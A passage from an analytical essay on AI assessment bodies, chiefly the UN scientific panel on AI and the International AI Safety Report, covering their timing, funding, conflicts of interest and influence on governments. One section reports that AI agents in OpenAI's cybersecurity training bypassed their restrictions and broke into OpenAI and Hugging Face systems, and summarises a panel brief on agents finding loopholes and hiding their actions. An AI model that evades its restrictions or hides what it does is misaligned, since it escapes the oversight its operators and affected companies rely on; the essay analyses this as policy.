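Governments did not really need a position, because the Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion and consensus-building, and it has no limits to tighten or treaty to amend. They shared the floor with companies, academics and campaigners. More than 30 of the panel's members planned to attend, according to the press release for its report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and the programme included a plenary on the science. UN News (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, compared AI safety rules with those for medicines and aircraft, which people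 trust because they are regulated. Others discussed data centres' energy use and their effects on the surrounding areas.

In Geneva, governments used the report mainly as a common starting point. There is little sign that it changed any country's position, though it may be unfair to expect that of a preliminary report at a first meeting. The ozone talks in London were still very different, because delegates had eleven months to study the findings and the power to change a treaty.

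Guterres drew a firmer conclusion than the panel had. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes him at the launch: "We can no longer say we did not know." But the panel had just explained that on some subjects, such as jobs, nobody knows. Guterres also told governments not to wait. He is a politician and the panel's mandate does not bind him, but a government that dislikes his message may blame the scientists for it.

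### A brief on the Hugging Face incident

Security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face soon tested how fast the panel could work. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed their restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel published its brief on 21 September, between seven and twelve weeks after the July breach of Hugging Face.

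That is very fast for an international body. An annual report would have covered the incident in 2027, and even the IPCC's short technical papers take about six months. The panel saved time because its members had been working together since March and nobody had to be recruited. Both companies had published accounts, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had investigated independently, so the panel could review evidence instead of gathering it. The panel also saved time by releasing the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

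World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly that week, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. Few assessments have reached so many senior people while they were already discussing the subject.

In its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way in which people could lose control of AI. As agents become more capable, they may get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, so stopping these agents does not show that people could stop stronger ones. The panel also points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, for example through incident reporting,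 but makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was bolder. It gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson", but treats as more serious the risk that agents will pick up their own goals from the way developers now train them. It concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". Xinhua used that word in its headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), which did not mention that the panel had declined to say how likely a severe loss of control is.

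Some official bodies responded to the brief quickly. Within two weeks, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), which discussed what the "scientific warning" meant for human rights. Lebanon has no national on the panel, so its response is a small example of the reach a UN mandate can give.

The most detailed criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it treated a failure of security and oversight as a new problem specific to AI agents. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because if a company gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly, the system will take a harmful shortcut. They think existing liability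 law gives governments grounds to act without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe.

Their explanation of the agents' behaviour is closer to the panel's than they suggest. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents inside another company's systems. If its training and tests rewarded them for getting in anyway, the agents' goals differed from their developer's, which researchers call misalignment. A company can be to blame for a misaligned system, and the panel also writes that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access.

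The critics are more persuasive about language. The brief says that words like "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand, but it also describes agents that, for the good of their group, "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Such wording could have practical consequences, because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an inquiry focused on the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. An investigator needs to know which manager approved the test and who was watching it. The panel had no power to find that out, but it could have said more plainly that the question remained open.

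The brief lists three difficulties with liability: proving what caused a loss, defining reasonable care, and making one firm pay for a very large disaster. Tucker and colleagues think this sidelines the obvious remedy. But the difficulties are real, and a scientific panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy was unlikely to do more than list them.

Salvaggio (2026) had already made this complaint about the preliminary report in July, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio praised one sentence saying that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, but objected that the report as a whole obscured those decisions. The panel therefore had early warning that some of its audience would read the brief this way.

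### Who employs the members, and who pays

Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unwelcome research. As far as outsiders can tell, the UN has neither barred such people, as the European Union did, nor balanced their interests against one another, as the organisers of the ozone treaty's technology panel did. The four cannot outvote the other 36, but the others may rely on them for answers about how companies build and test their models.

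Reliance on companies also affects the evidence. The preliminary report devotes two pages to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out that the main claims rest on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's project. The abilities were real. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month the year before. But the panel should have told readers that this account came from the companies involved, as the International AI Safety Report does by marking company sources with asterisks.

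The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published a week after the panel's report, criticizes the panel for naming its donors without saying how much each gave or how it manages their influence and its members' own interests. It also asks whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC. The September press release said that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it did not address the funding.

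Four days after the press release, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

An admitted conflict does not show that anyone changed a finding. The brief was not flattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence against the crudest kind of bias, but subtler kinds are harder to rule out. Tucker and colleagues argue that talk of uncontrollable agents makes a company's product sound powerful while drawing attention away from its managers, and someone who already suspects this will take the funding ties as confirmation. The easiest remedy, which Britain's delegate suggested in February, is for the panel to publish its rules, the size of each donation and a list of who stood aside from which discussion.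 Outsiders could then judge the conflicts for themselves.

The UN set up another group on AI at about the same time. The AI for Good Global Commission was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended there. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also supplies people to the panel's secretariat, convened the commission, with the head of the software company Salesforce as a co-chair. Common Dreams lists the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among the members. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, but ministers could easily confuse the two because both are UN groups on AI with meetings in Geneva that week.

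### Two reports with one chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the two projects resemble each other in more than their leadership.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
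| Governments' part | Nominees comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the members |
| Government approval of the text | No | No |
| Between full reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Latest report | February 2026, about 155 pages | July 2026, about 45 pages |

Pouget and colleagues recommended two institutions, and the slower one, a UN process in which governments take part, still does not exist. The UN has instead created a second quick, independent group. It is more representative than the first, and a General Assembly vote gives it a stronger claim to speak to every country. But neither group asks governments to accept its findings, so nothing serves the purpose that line-by-line approval serves at the IPCC.

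On paper, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report cover fairly separate subjects. The panel covers those the report dropped in 2026, such as bias and privacy, along with languages, schools and children's rights. But the panel's first brief was about loss of control, which the report already covers and which Bengio has worried about for years. A Key Update to the report could have covered the same subject, though it would not have had the General Assembly as its audience. The panel has not explained how it chooses its topics, and members who care more about jobs or children may reasonably ask when it will cover them.

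Because Bengio leads both groups, each at least knows what the other is doing. But this also makes agreement between them weak evidence that a finding is sound, and doubts about Bengio can damage both at once. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) notes that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason the government gave was his position as chair of the report. Bengio has also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds one of his projects. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but objects that nobody seems to check how the roles fit together.

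Some duplication between the two projects may be worthwhile, because either could lose its support. The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on the British government. The UN panel's members have a mandate until February 2029 that doesn't depend on Britain, but the panel relies on donations.

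## How early a body must start, and whether AI's bodies are early enough

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made general-purpose AI famous, in November 2022. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report less than a year later, a shorter gap between alarm and commissioning than for any of the older bodies. The table gives the main dates for seven bodies, with the time since the previous date in brackets.

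| Body | First alarm | Mandate | First report | First major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Bravo test, Mar 1954 | Dec 1955 (21 months) | Aug 1958 (32 months) | Partial test ban, July 1963 (59 months) |
| Ozone treaty panels | CFC theory, June 1974 | Oct 1988 (14 years) | July 1989 (9 months) | London tightening, June 1990 (11 months) |
| IPCC | Third Villach workshop, Oct 1985 | June 1987 (20 months) | Aug 1990 (38 months) | Climate convention, June 1992 (22 months) |
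| IPBES | Earth Summit, June 1992 | June 2010 (18 years) | Feb 2016 (68 months) | Global framework, Dec 2022 (82 months) |
| International AI Safety Report | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 (11 months) | May 2024 (6 months) | SB 53, Sept 2025 (16 months), indirectly |
| California working group | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Sept 2024 (22 months) | June 2025 (9 months) | SB 53, Sept 2025 (3 months) |
| UN scientific panel on AI | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Sept 2024 (22 months) | July 2026 (21 months) | None yet |

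The first column involves the most guesswork. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* suggests several candidates besides ChatGPT for AI's equivalent of the Villach workshops, including the open letters about existential risk, the Bletchley summit and the chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. For the climate, counting from the first Villach workshop in 1980 would add almost five years to the IPCC's lag. No single event raised the alarm about biodiversity loss, so the table uses the Earth Summit, though conservationists had been worried for years by then. The ozone row is the oddest because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before its own panels existed. Scientists assessed the ozone layer repeatedly after 1974, so the 14 years measure the wait for those panels, not for evidence.

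Seven hand-picked cases can't show that founding a body earlier leads to better decisions. The table includes only panels that governments created for risks that became famous. It leaves out panels that were proposed but never founded, and risks that governments handled tolerably well without a panel. Alarm about a risk can also speed up both the founding of a panel and the policy decision, which would make a quick panel look more influential than it was.

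The cases show that an international group can publish a provisional review within six months of its commission. They also show that a prompt start doesn't guarantee a prompt decision, since the test-ban treaty came almost five years after UNSCEAR's first report. The time from mandate to report seems to depend heavily on how many governments have to agree on procedure. IPBES, whose members negotiated every rule, took more than eleven times as long as Bengio's first team, though it also had to get its text approved.

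### Decisions due in 2027

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He urged governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, basic transparency requirements and support for countries that need help applying them. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a more modest starting point, in which countries would agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

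This is a weak policy window because Guterres can't set governments a deadline, leaves office at the end of December, and asked them only to "begin discussions". But world leaders are interested in the issue. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

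Britain's window has a firmer date, because it will host the G20 in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the summit to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and bad actors should not get hold of the technology. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

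Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as likely obstacles. The G20 decides by consensus, so either country could block the text.

The third window is in Washington. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This Congress ends in early January, when any bills it hasn't passed will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Most measures in one of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would also take 18 months to come into effect. The timing condition doesn't include that delay because it covers only the time up to the decision.

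### One year, worked through

Suppose governments take Guterres literally and aim to finish by 23 November 2027. Suppose also that on the day of his speech they had agreed to create a new body to advise the negotiators, and that it worked at the pace of an earlier one.

| Pace of | Months to first report | Report appears | Time left for uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 6 | May 2027 | 6 months |
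| California working group | 9 | August 2027 | 3 months |
| UN panel, from the Assembly's resolution | 10 | September 2027 | 2 months |
| UN panel, from the Global Digital Compact | 21 | August 2028 | 9 months late |
| IPCC, from its first session | 21 | August 2028 | 9 months late |
| IPCC, from the WMO resolution | 38 | January 2030 | 26 months late |
| IPBES | 68 | July 2032 | 56 months late |

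The UN panel appears twice because the time it took depends heavily on the start date used. The ten-month figure leaves out the eleven months that governments spent negotiating the mandate. A new body could avoid such negotiations only if governments copied an existing mandate without reopening it.

Even the fastest case in the table is probably too slow. The ozone negotiators took 11 months to turn their panels' findings into the London decision, and they already had a treaty, a voting rule and a scheduled meeting. Adding those 11 months to six months of set-up and drafting gives 17 months, which runs to April 2028.

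If uptake takes eleven months, as it did in the ozone negotiations, an assessment must be published by 23 December 2026 to meet the deadline. That leaves the documents that already exist: the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel's preliminary report and the shorter papers from both groups. If uptake took eight months, as it did between the IPCC's 1.5 °C report and Britain's net-zero law, the cut-off would be late March 2027. At California's pace it would be late August, well after the UN panel's first full report, due in May. But Britain and California each had to persuade only their own legislature.

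The calculation is a little too strict, because negotiators can talk to scientists before a report is finished and can use short papers while they work on the text. On 22 November, the UN panel released a brief about building countries' capacity to manage AI, and Guterres recommended it at the summit the next day. The brief urges countries to test AI systems in their own languages, since models often perform worse, and can be less safe, outside the major languages.

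Burnham was about as quick. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter dated 29 November, and he read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next afternoon. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The prime minister presented his four guardrails at the same hearing, and the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him saying that he had put AI at the top of the G20 agenda in September. So the letter supported a decision he had mostly made already. The institute tests models and is not an assessment body in the strict sense, but its letter shows how quickly advice can be drafted and used when the experts are already employed and the reader has asked for their view.

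For frontier AI, the assessment groups already exist and can produce a brief in a couple of months, so the slow step is getting governments to act on the advice. A prime minister can give a speech the day after receiving it, but getting twenty governments to sign an agreement takes much longer, and a faster panel would do little to change that. In biodiversity the slow step was founding the panel, and in climate it is now drafting the reports.

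The timing condition misses an earlier delay. Companies have to release the evidence before anyone can review it, and a panel can't make up for withheld evidence by changing how it drafts its report. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs at the hearing, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### What the forecasts change

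Guterres's year is a political target. The technology may allow more time than that, or less, and the forecasters disagree by decades.

The forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

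The same group's dates have moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate. After missing by that much in three months, their forecasts could miss again, in either direction. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

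The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, is at the other end. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster (somebody with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, so they evidently think AI will take much longer to master everything else than to code well. They answered before METR published its estimate.

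Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, is somewhere in between. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

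These forecasts describe different milestones, so they can't simply be averaged, and a policy window may close before or after any of them. Still, treating each date as the deadline shows how much the date affects whether AI's assessment bodies are early enough.

If the deadline is July 2027, one of the AI Futures Project's central estimates, a new body working at the Bletchley pace would report in late May, leaving less than two months for uptake. That is too little time to justify founding a new panel, so governments would have to act on what they already have, probably through national decisions. If the deadline is the start of 2040, a body that followed the IPCC's course from mandate to convention would finish by November 2031, eight years early. Even a body that took as long as IPBES, 150 months from mandate to global framework, would finish in May 2039. If the deadline is 2047, almost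 any design would be in time.

Choosing a design from the median forecast alone would be a mistake. A minister who shares Erdil's view has until 2040 on the median, but also a one-in-five chance of having about two years. That minister should want a fast body now, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The long forecasts make a slow, inclusive process worth starting too, but in addition to a fast one, not in place of it.

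### Founding a body before the alarm

The surest way to meet the timing condition is to set up the body before it is needed. The test-ban seismologists' group started 18 years before the negotiations it served, and it had a detection system to offer when the diplomats were ready. The table of lags omits the group because no sudden alarm prompted it.

This is hard to copy deliberately. Governments rarely pay for a panel on a danger that nobody is worried about, and the few that do may ask it the wrong question, as happened with the royal commission that worried about dust from motor cars. The seismologists were lucky because it was already clear in 1976 that a full nuclear test ban would need a way to detect underground explosions.

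It is too late to set up a body early for frontier AI in general, but there will be further alarms, and the existing groups can be in place before them. The UN and EU panels both had their members when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both contributed something useful within a few months. Being early now mostly means keeping these groups running through quiet periods. That is a reason to spend money and diplomatic effort on securing their funding and access to company data before creating another panel.

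### A fast report beside a slow one

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed pairing a slow UN report, which governments would help to write, with a quicker annual one by independent scientists. The annual report would have a permanent home and a long-term budget, and they considered three hosts. The network of national AI safety institutes knows the technology and the companies but consists mainly of rich, friendly countries. The OECD has long experience of annual expert reports, but it needs the agreement of 38 members and would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, is more neutral and inclusive but often depends on project-by-project funding. Pouget and colleagues recommended keeping the British arrangement until something better was ready, and more than two years later it is still in place.

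They also suggested that the UN could formally request the annual report as evidence for its own, and that the two groups could share advisers or attend each other's meetings. But they warned against linking the publication dates, because a dispute in the UN would then delay the scientists' report. Informal influence can be enough. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, influenced UN work in the 2000s mainly because people found it useful.

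The UN instead set up an independent panel similar to UNSCEAR, a model that Pouget and colleagues had thought a poor fit for AI. They feared that a scientist-led UN process might water down the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to win governments over. The discussion doesn't seem to have been watered down so far, since the panel's first brief was about losing control of AI. The fear about governments looks better founded, because they don't have to accept the panel's findings.

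If governments also started the slow process now, a panel moving at the IPCC's pace would publish its first report in January 2030. That would be too late to be useful if the AI Futures Project is right, but quite useful if Erdil's median is right. The main drawback is that the diplomats who would spend 2027 arguing about the panel's rules of procedure are often the same people who would negotiate the framework or the Manchester Compact, and small delegations can't do both. Arguments about rules can last a long time, as they have at the chemicals panel.

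The General Assembly could provide some of the same benefit more easily by passing a resolution acknowledging the AI panel's full report in May. It regularly does this for UNSCEAR's reports, which Pouget and colleagues say strengthens the committee's legitimacy. Such a resolution would commit governments to much less than line-by-line approval of the findings, but it could take weeks instead of years. Because the Assembly can decide by majority vote, the United States could object without stopping it.

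### Waiting for a risk awareness moment

A more sceptical view is that governments will not accept strict limits on AI until they are frightened enough, so a panel founded before then will have no one to advise. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Oliver Guest, one of Pouget's co-authors, calls this turning point a "risk awareness moment". After it, concern about extreme risks is so high among the people who matter that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He estimated that the United States, its allies and China might need about four years from such a moment to negotiate limits on advanced AI. Guest's concept can make waiting look sensible, but it doesn't by itself imply that anyone should wait.

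His own estimate gives that argument some support. If the moment came in November 2026, the negotiators would finish around November 2030. A body founded when the moment came and working at the IPCC's pace would report in January 2030, ten months before they finished. If negotiations take that long, the panel doesn't need to start before the moment comes. But waiting fails if governments move quickly, as Guterres wants them to, because a panel that starts when they do will still be choosing its members while they draft the text.

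It is also hard to know when the moment has come. The number of leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly and the warnings from developers, which Burnham says helped to prompt his announcement, suggest that it has. On the other hand, Guterres insisted in Bridgetown that the aim was "not to stop innovation", and the British guardrails concern oversight and openness, not a halt to training. The American government has restricted individual models but voted against a UN panel that has no power to impose restrictions. Guest defines the moment by whether extreme measures are possible, which nobody can find out until somebody seriously proposes one. People can therefore identify the moment only afterwards, which makes it a poor signal for when to start a body.

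### The case against an "IPCC for AI"

Some critics oppose having any panel. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that favours free markets and opposes much environmental regulation, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* soon after the Bletchley summit. It repeats three complaints about the IPCC: its reports stress risks and play down uncertainties and good news, scientists feel pressure to conform, and governments fill the author teams with people who share their politics. CEI also worried that an AI panel could go on to approve frontier models before companies release them.

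That last fear has not come true. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel can approve or block a model. The release delays in 2026 came from the American government, which had declined to back either group a few months earlier.

The complaint about pessimism is hard to assess because other critics, according to Pouget and colleagues, accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that an assessment is right, but it does suggest that the line-by-line approval CEI dislikes restrains alarm at least as often as it encourages it.

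Conformity is the more serious worry for AI. The field is small, and few of its experts are independent. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, 42% of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2011. By 2022 the share was under 20%, and more than 70% went into industry. A panel that avoids company employees has to choose from the rest, many of whom have worked together. The same person chairs both international groups, so a mistaken assumption could easily go unchallenged in both. Governments have less chance to stack the author team of the International AI Safety Report, but its arrangement concentrates the problem in the choice of chair.

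These are stronger reasons to design a panel carefully than to have none, because governments without a panel still get advice from other sources, as they did from rival ozone reports before 1986. On AI, those sources would include developers' own accounts of their models, which are hardly less biased than a panel.

### Agreeing too soon, and studying instead of acting

One weakness of a fast panel is that it may declare an agreement the evidence can't support. The clearest example is the 1958 Geneva conference, whose figures on underground tests lasted only a few months. The dispute that followed did more damage than admitting ignorance would have, because one side had come to rely on the agreed figures.

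A panel forecasting AI progress might similarly be tempted to settle on one date, such as 2037, halfway between 2027 and 2047. That date would be useless to a minister who has to prepare for either, and few of the forecasters would defend it. It would be more honest to publish the range, say who holds which view, and explain what evidence would change their minds. The essay on the OECD's site sensibly argues that experts can reach a consensus about what is not known.

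The other danger is that governments set up a panel to put off a decision. The Eisenhower and Reagan administrations were both more comfortable with expert committees than with commitments. Lifland and colleagues think developers urgently need to pause or slow down, and in their view a government that spends 2027 commissioning another review would waste the only year it has. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Bridgetown summit that the horse had "already bolted from the stables".

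Studying a risk doesn't always delay action. UNSCEAR's report embarrassed the governments that had hoped it would reassure people, and California's working group made a law easier to sign. But in both cases, somebody kept pushing for a decision while the experts worked. A panel becomes a substitute for action when governments agree to wait for it and set no date for deciding.

An international negotiation can serve the same purpose as a panel. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. In the meantime, it plans to pass a cyber security bill and is putting another £500 million into testing frontier AI and related defences. But if the Manchester summit in November 2027 ends without a compact,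 Britain will have neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

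## What makes governments act on an assessment

The UN panel's full report is due in May 2027, six months before the G20 summit in Manchester. That may be early enough, but governments can ignore an assessment even when it arrives on time. In the 1990s scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment mainly for the parties to the new biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. Cash and colleagues say this was because the parties had little interest in the questions it answered.

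### A theory built from cases

In their terms, the biodiversity assessment lacked salience. They argue that users must also find an assessment credible and legitimate, and that doing very well on two of the three rarely makes up for failing on the third.

Clark and colleagues describe how the theory developed during a long research project on environmental assessments. At first the researchers expected a report's content, and its authors' links to policymakers, to explain most of its influence. After a round of case studies, they decided that good science explained too little. They asked the case-study authors to re-examine the same cases for salience and legitimacy as well, and added new cases about local decisions. They also widened their definition of influence from changes in what governments do to include changes in who takes part in a debate and what those participants believe.

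The resulting 2006 book, edited by Ronald Mitchell and three colleagues, has nine case studies. One examines why Poles and Bulgarians responded differently to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned, and attributes the difference to how the organisers ran each assessment, from collecting data to writing the final text. Another examines why only some farmers in Zimbabwe used El Niño rainfall forecasts when deciding what to plant.

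The clearest comparison in Cash and colleagues is between southwest Nebraska and parts of Texas, two areas of the American Great Plains where farmers have been pumping too much groundwater from an aquifer. In Nebraska, farmers and state managers told scientists which rules they were considering, such as a cap on pumping, and asked how each would affect the water supply. Federal scientists contributed the modelling, university researchers added economics and agronomy, and technicians measured local wells. A district manager and an agricultural adviser carried questions and answers between the groups. In Texas, local managers were also ready to regulate but had no such ties to scientists, and in the late 1990s they still lacked evidence that would convince their constituents.

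The Nebraskans seem to have improved all three qualities at once, since farmers who helped choose the questions and supply the data had more reason to trust the answers. Often, though, improving one quality weakens another. Officials who help plan an assessment make it more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect them of steering the science. Scientists who keep officials away protect their reputation but may answer questions that officials don't need answered. Adding countries makes the process fairer, but it can also broaden the subject until the original users lose interest. An AI panel that takes on schools, languages and jobs risks losing the interest of a regulator who wants to know about cyberattacks.

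The order of work sometimes helps. In an American national assessment of climate change, regional groups discussed what to study before a narrower group of experts did the analysis. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, say an organiser can mainly adjust who takes part, how they frame the problem and what they cover. But Cash and colleagues admit they have found no formula for the right balance.

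### How far anyone can test it

The theory is hard to prove wrong. Cash and colleagues say that each quality must reach a minimum level, which varies between issues and over time, but they don't say what that level is. When an assessment fails, a researcher can nearly always find a user who thought it irrelevant, doubtful or unfair, and conclude that this caused the failure. In a proper test, researchers would ask users what they thought of the assessment before anyone knew whether it had succeeded.

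Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to explore ideas and left the testing to others. But evidence could refute one of their claims, that all three qualities are necessary, though not sufficient, for influence. An influential assessment that its users thought unfair would count against it. Their own book contains a possible example, in which assessments of persistent pollutants that focused on Europe and North America strongly influenced worldwide negotiations. A defender could reply that other governments must have found those assessments fair enough, but this reply is always available because Clark and colleagues don't state how fair an assessment must be.

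Later work has not settled whether the three qualities predict which assessments governments will use. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the best-known statement of the theory, says only that efforts to use science are "more likely to be effective" if they strengthen all three together. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses much the same qualities as a framework for studying committees. People evidently find them a helpful checklist, but that doesn't show that they predict use.

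Many of the cases also involve farmers or water managers, who benefit from a correct answer, while a government bargaining with a rival may benefit more from disputing it.

### Experts inside the government

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, put more weight on where the experts work. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he called the important groups "epistemic communities", which he defined as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what governments should broadly aim for. Ministers turn to such people when they face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis. Some of the experts get jobs in ministries, where they can write the rules themselves.

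Haas developed the idea in *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), a study of how countries that distrusted one another came to cooperate against marine pollution. He found that governments supported the effort more strongly and adopted stricter domestic controls when ecologists and their allies had gained influence in the administration. Algeria was among the countries that were at first suspicious of environmental controls but later supported them.

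This explains how a finding gets from a report into a decision, which the three qualities leave vague. It also fits the ozone treaty, where Victor Buxton helped lead both the technology panel and the negotiations that used its work. The theory's weakness is that governments choose whom to hire. A minister who already wants to reduce pollution will appoint ecologists, and their influence will then look greater than it is.

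Frontier AI may not have an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its experts share methods but disagree about the gravest risks and what governments should do. Several networks with different beliefs compete for the same posts, so a change of government can replace one network with another.

### Interests and cheap solutions

Many scholars of international relations doubt that assessments matter much. According to Clark and colleagues, these scholars think governments discount information from others because they assume it was put out to gain an advantage. The Soviet delegation reacted this way to the American earthquake data in 1959.

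In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted a country's position on a treaty from how badly the problem would hurt it and how much a solution would cost. Countries that would suffer badly and can fix the problem cheaply push for a treaty, while those that would suffer little and pay a lot hold it back. On this account, the cost of substitutes explains why governments phased out CFCs but not fossil fuels, and the quality of the assessments hardly matters.

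Clark and colleagues report that two of the nine case studies in the Harvard researchers' own book also attribute the influence of assessments largely to changes in the political context, rather than in the assessments. One examines why the 1985 Villach workshop changed the climate debate when earlier assessments had not. The other examines why acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe.

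The interest-based view is incomplete, however, because a government can't act on its vulnerability without knowing about it. In the case of CFCs, governments learned of it from atmospheric scientists. Interests probably explain which countries lead and how far they go better than assessments do, but assessments may better explain when governments notice that they have an interest.

For AI, the interest-based view predicts that governments will adopt light requirements, such as incident reports and published safety plans, and avoid anything that would slow their own companies down. So far, SB 53 and Burnham's four guardrails fit that prediction fairly well.

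### Experiments on officials

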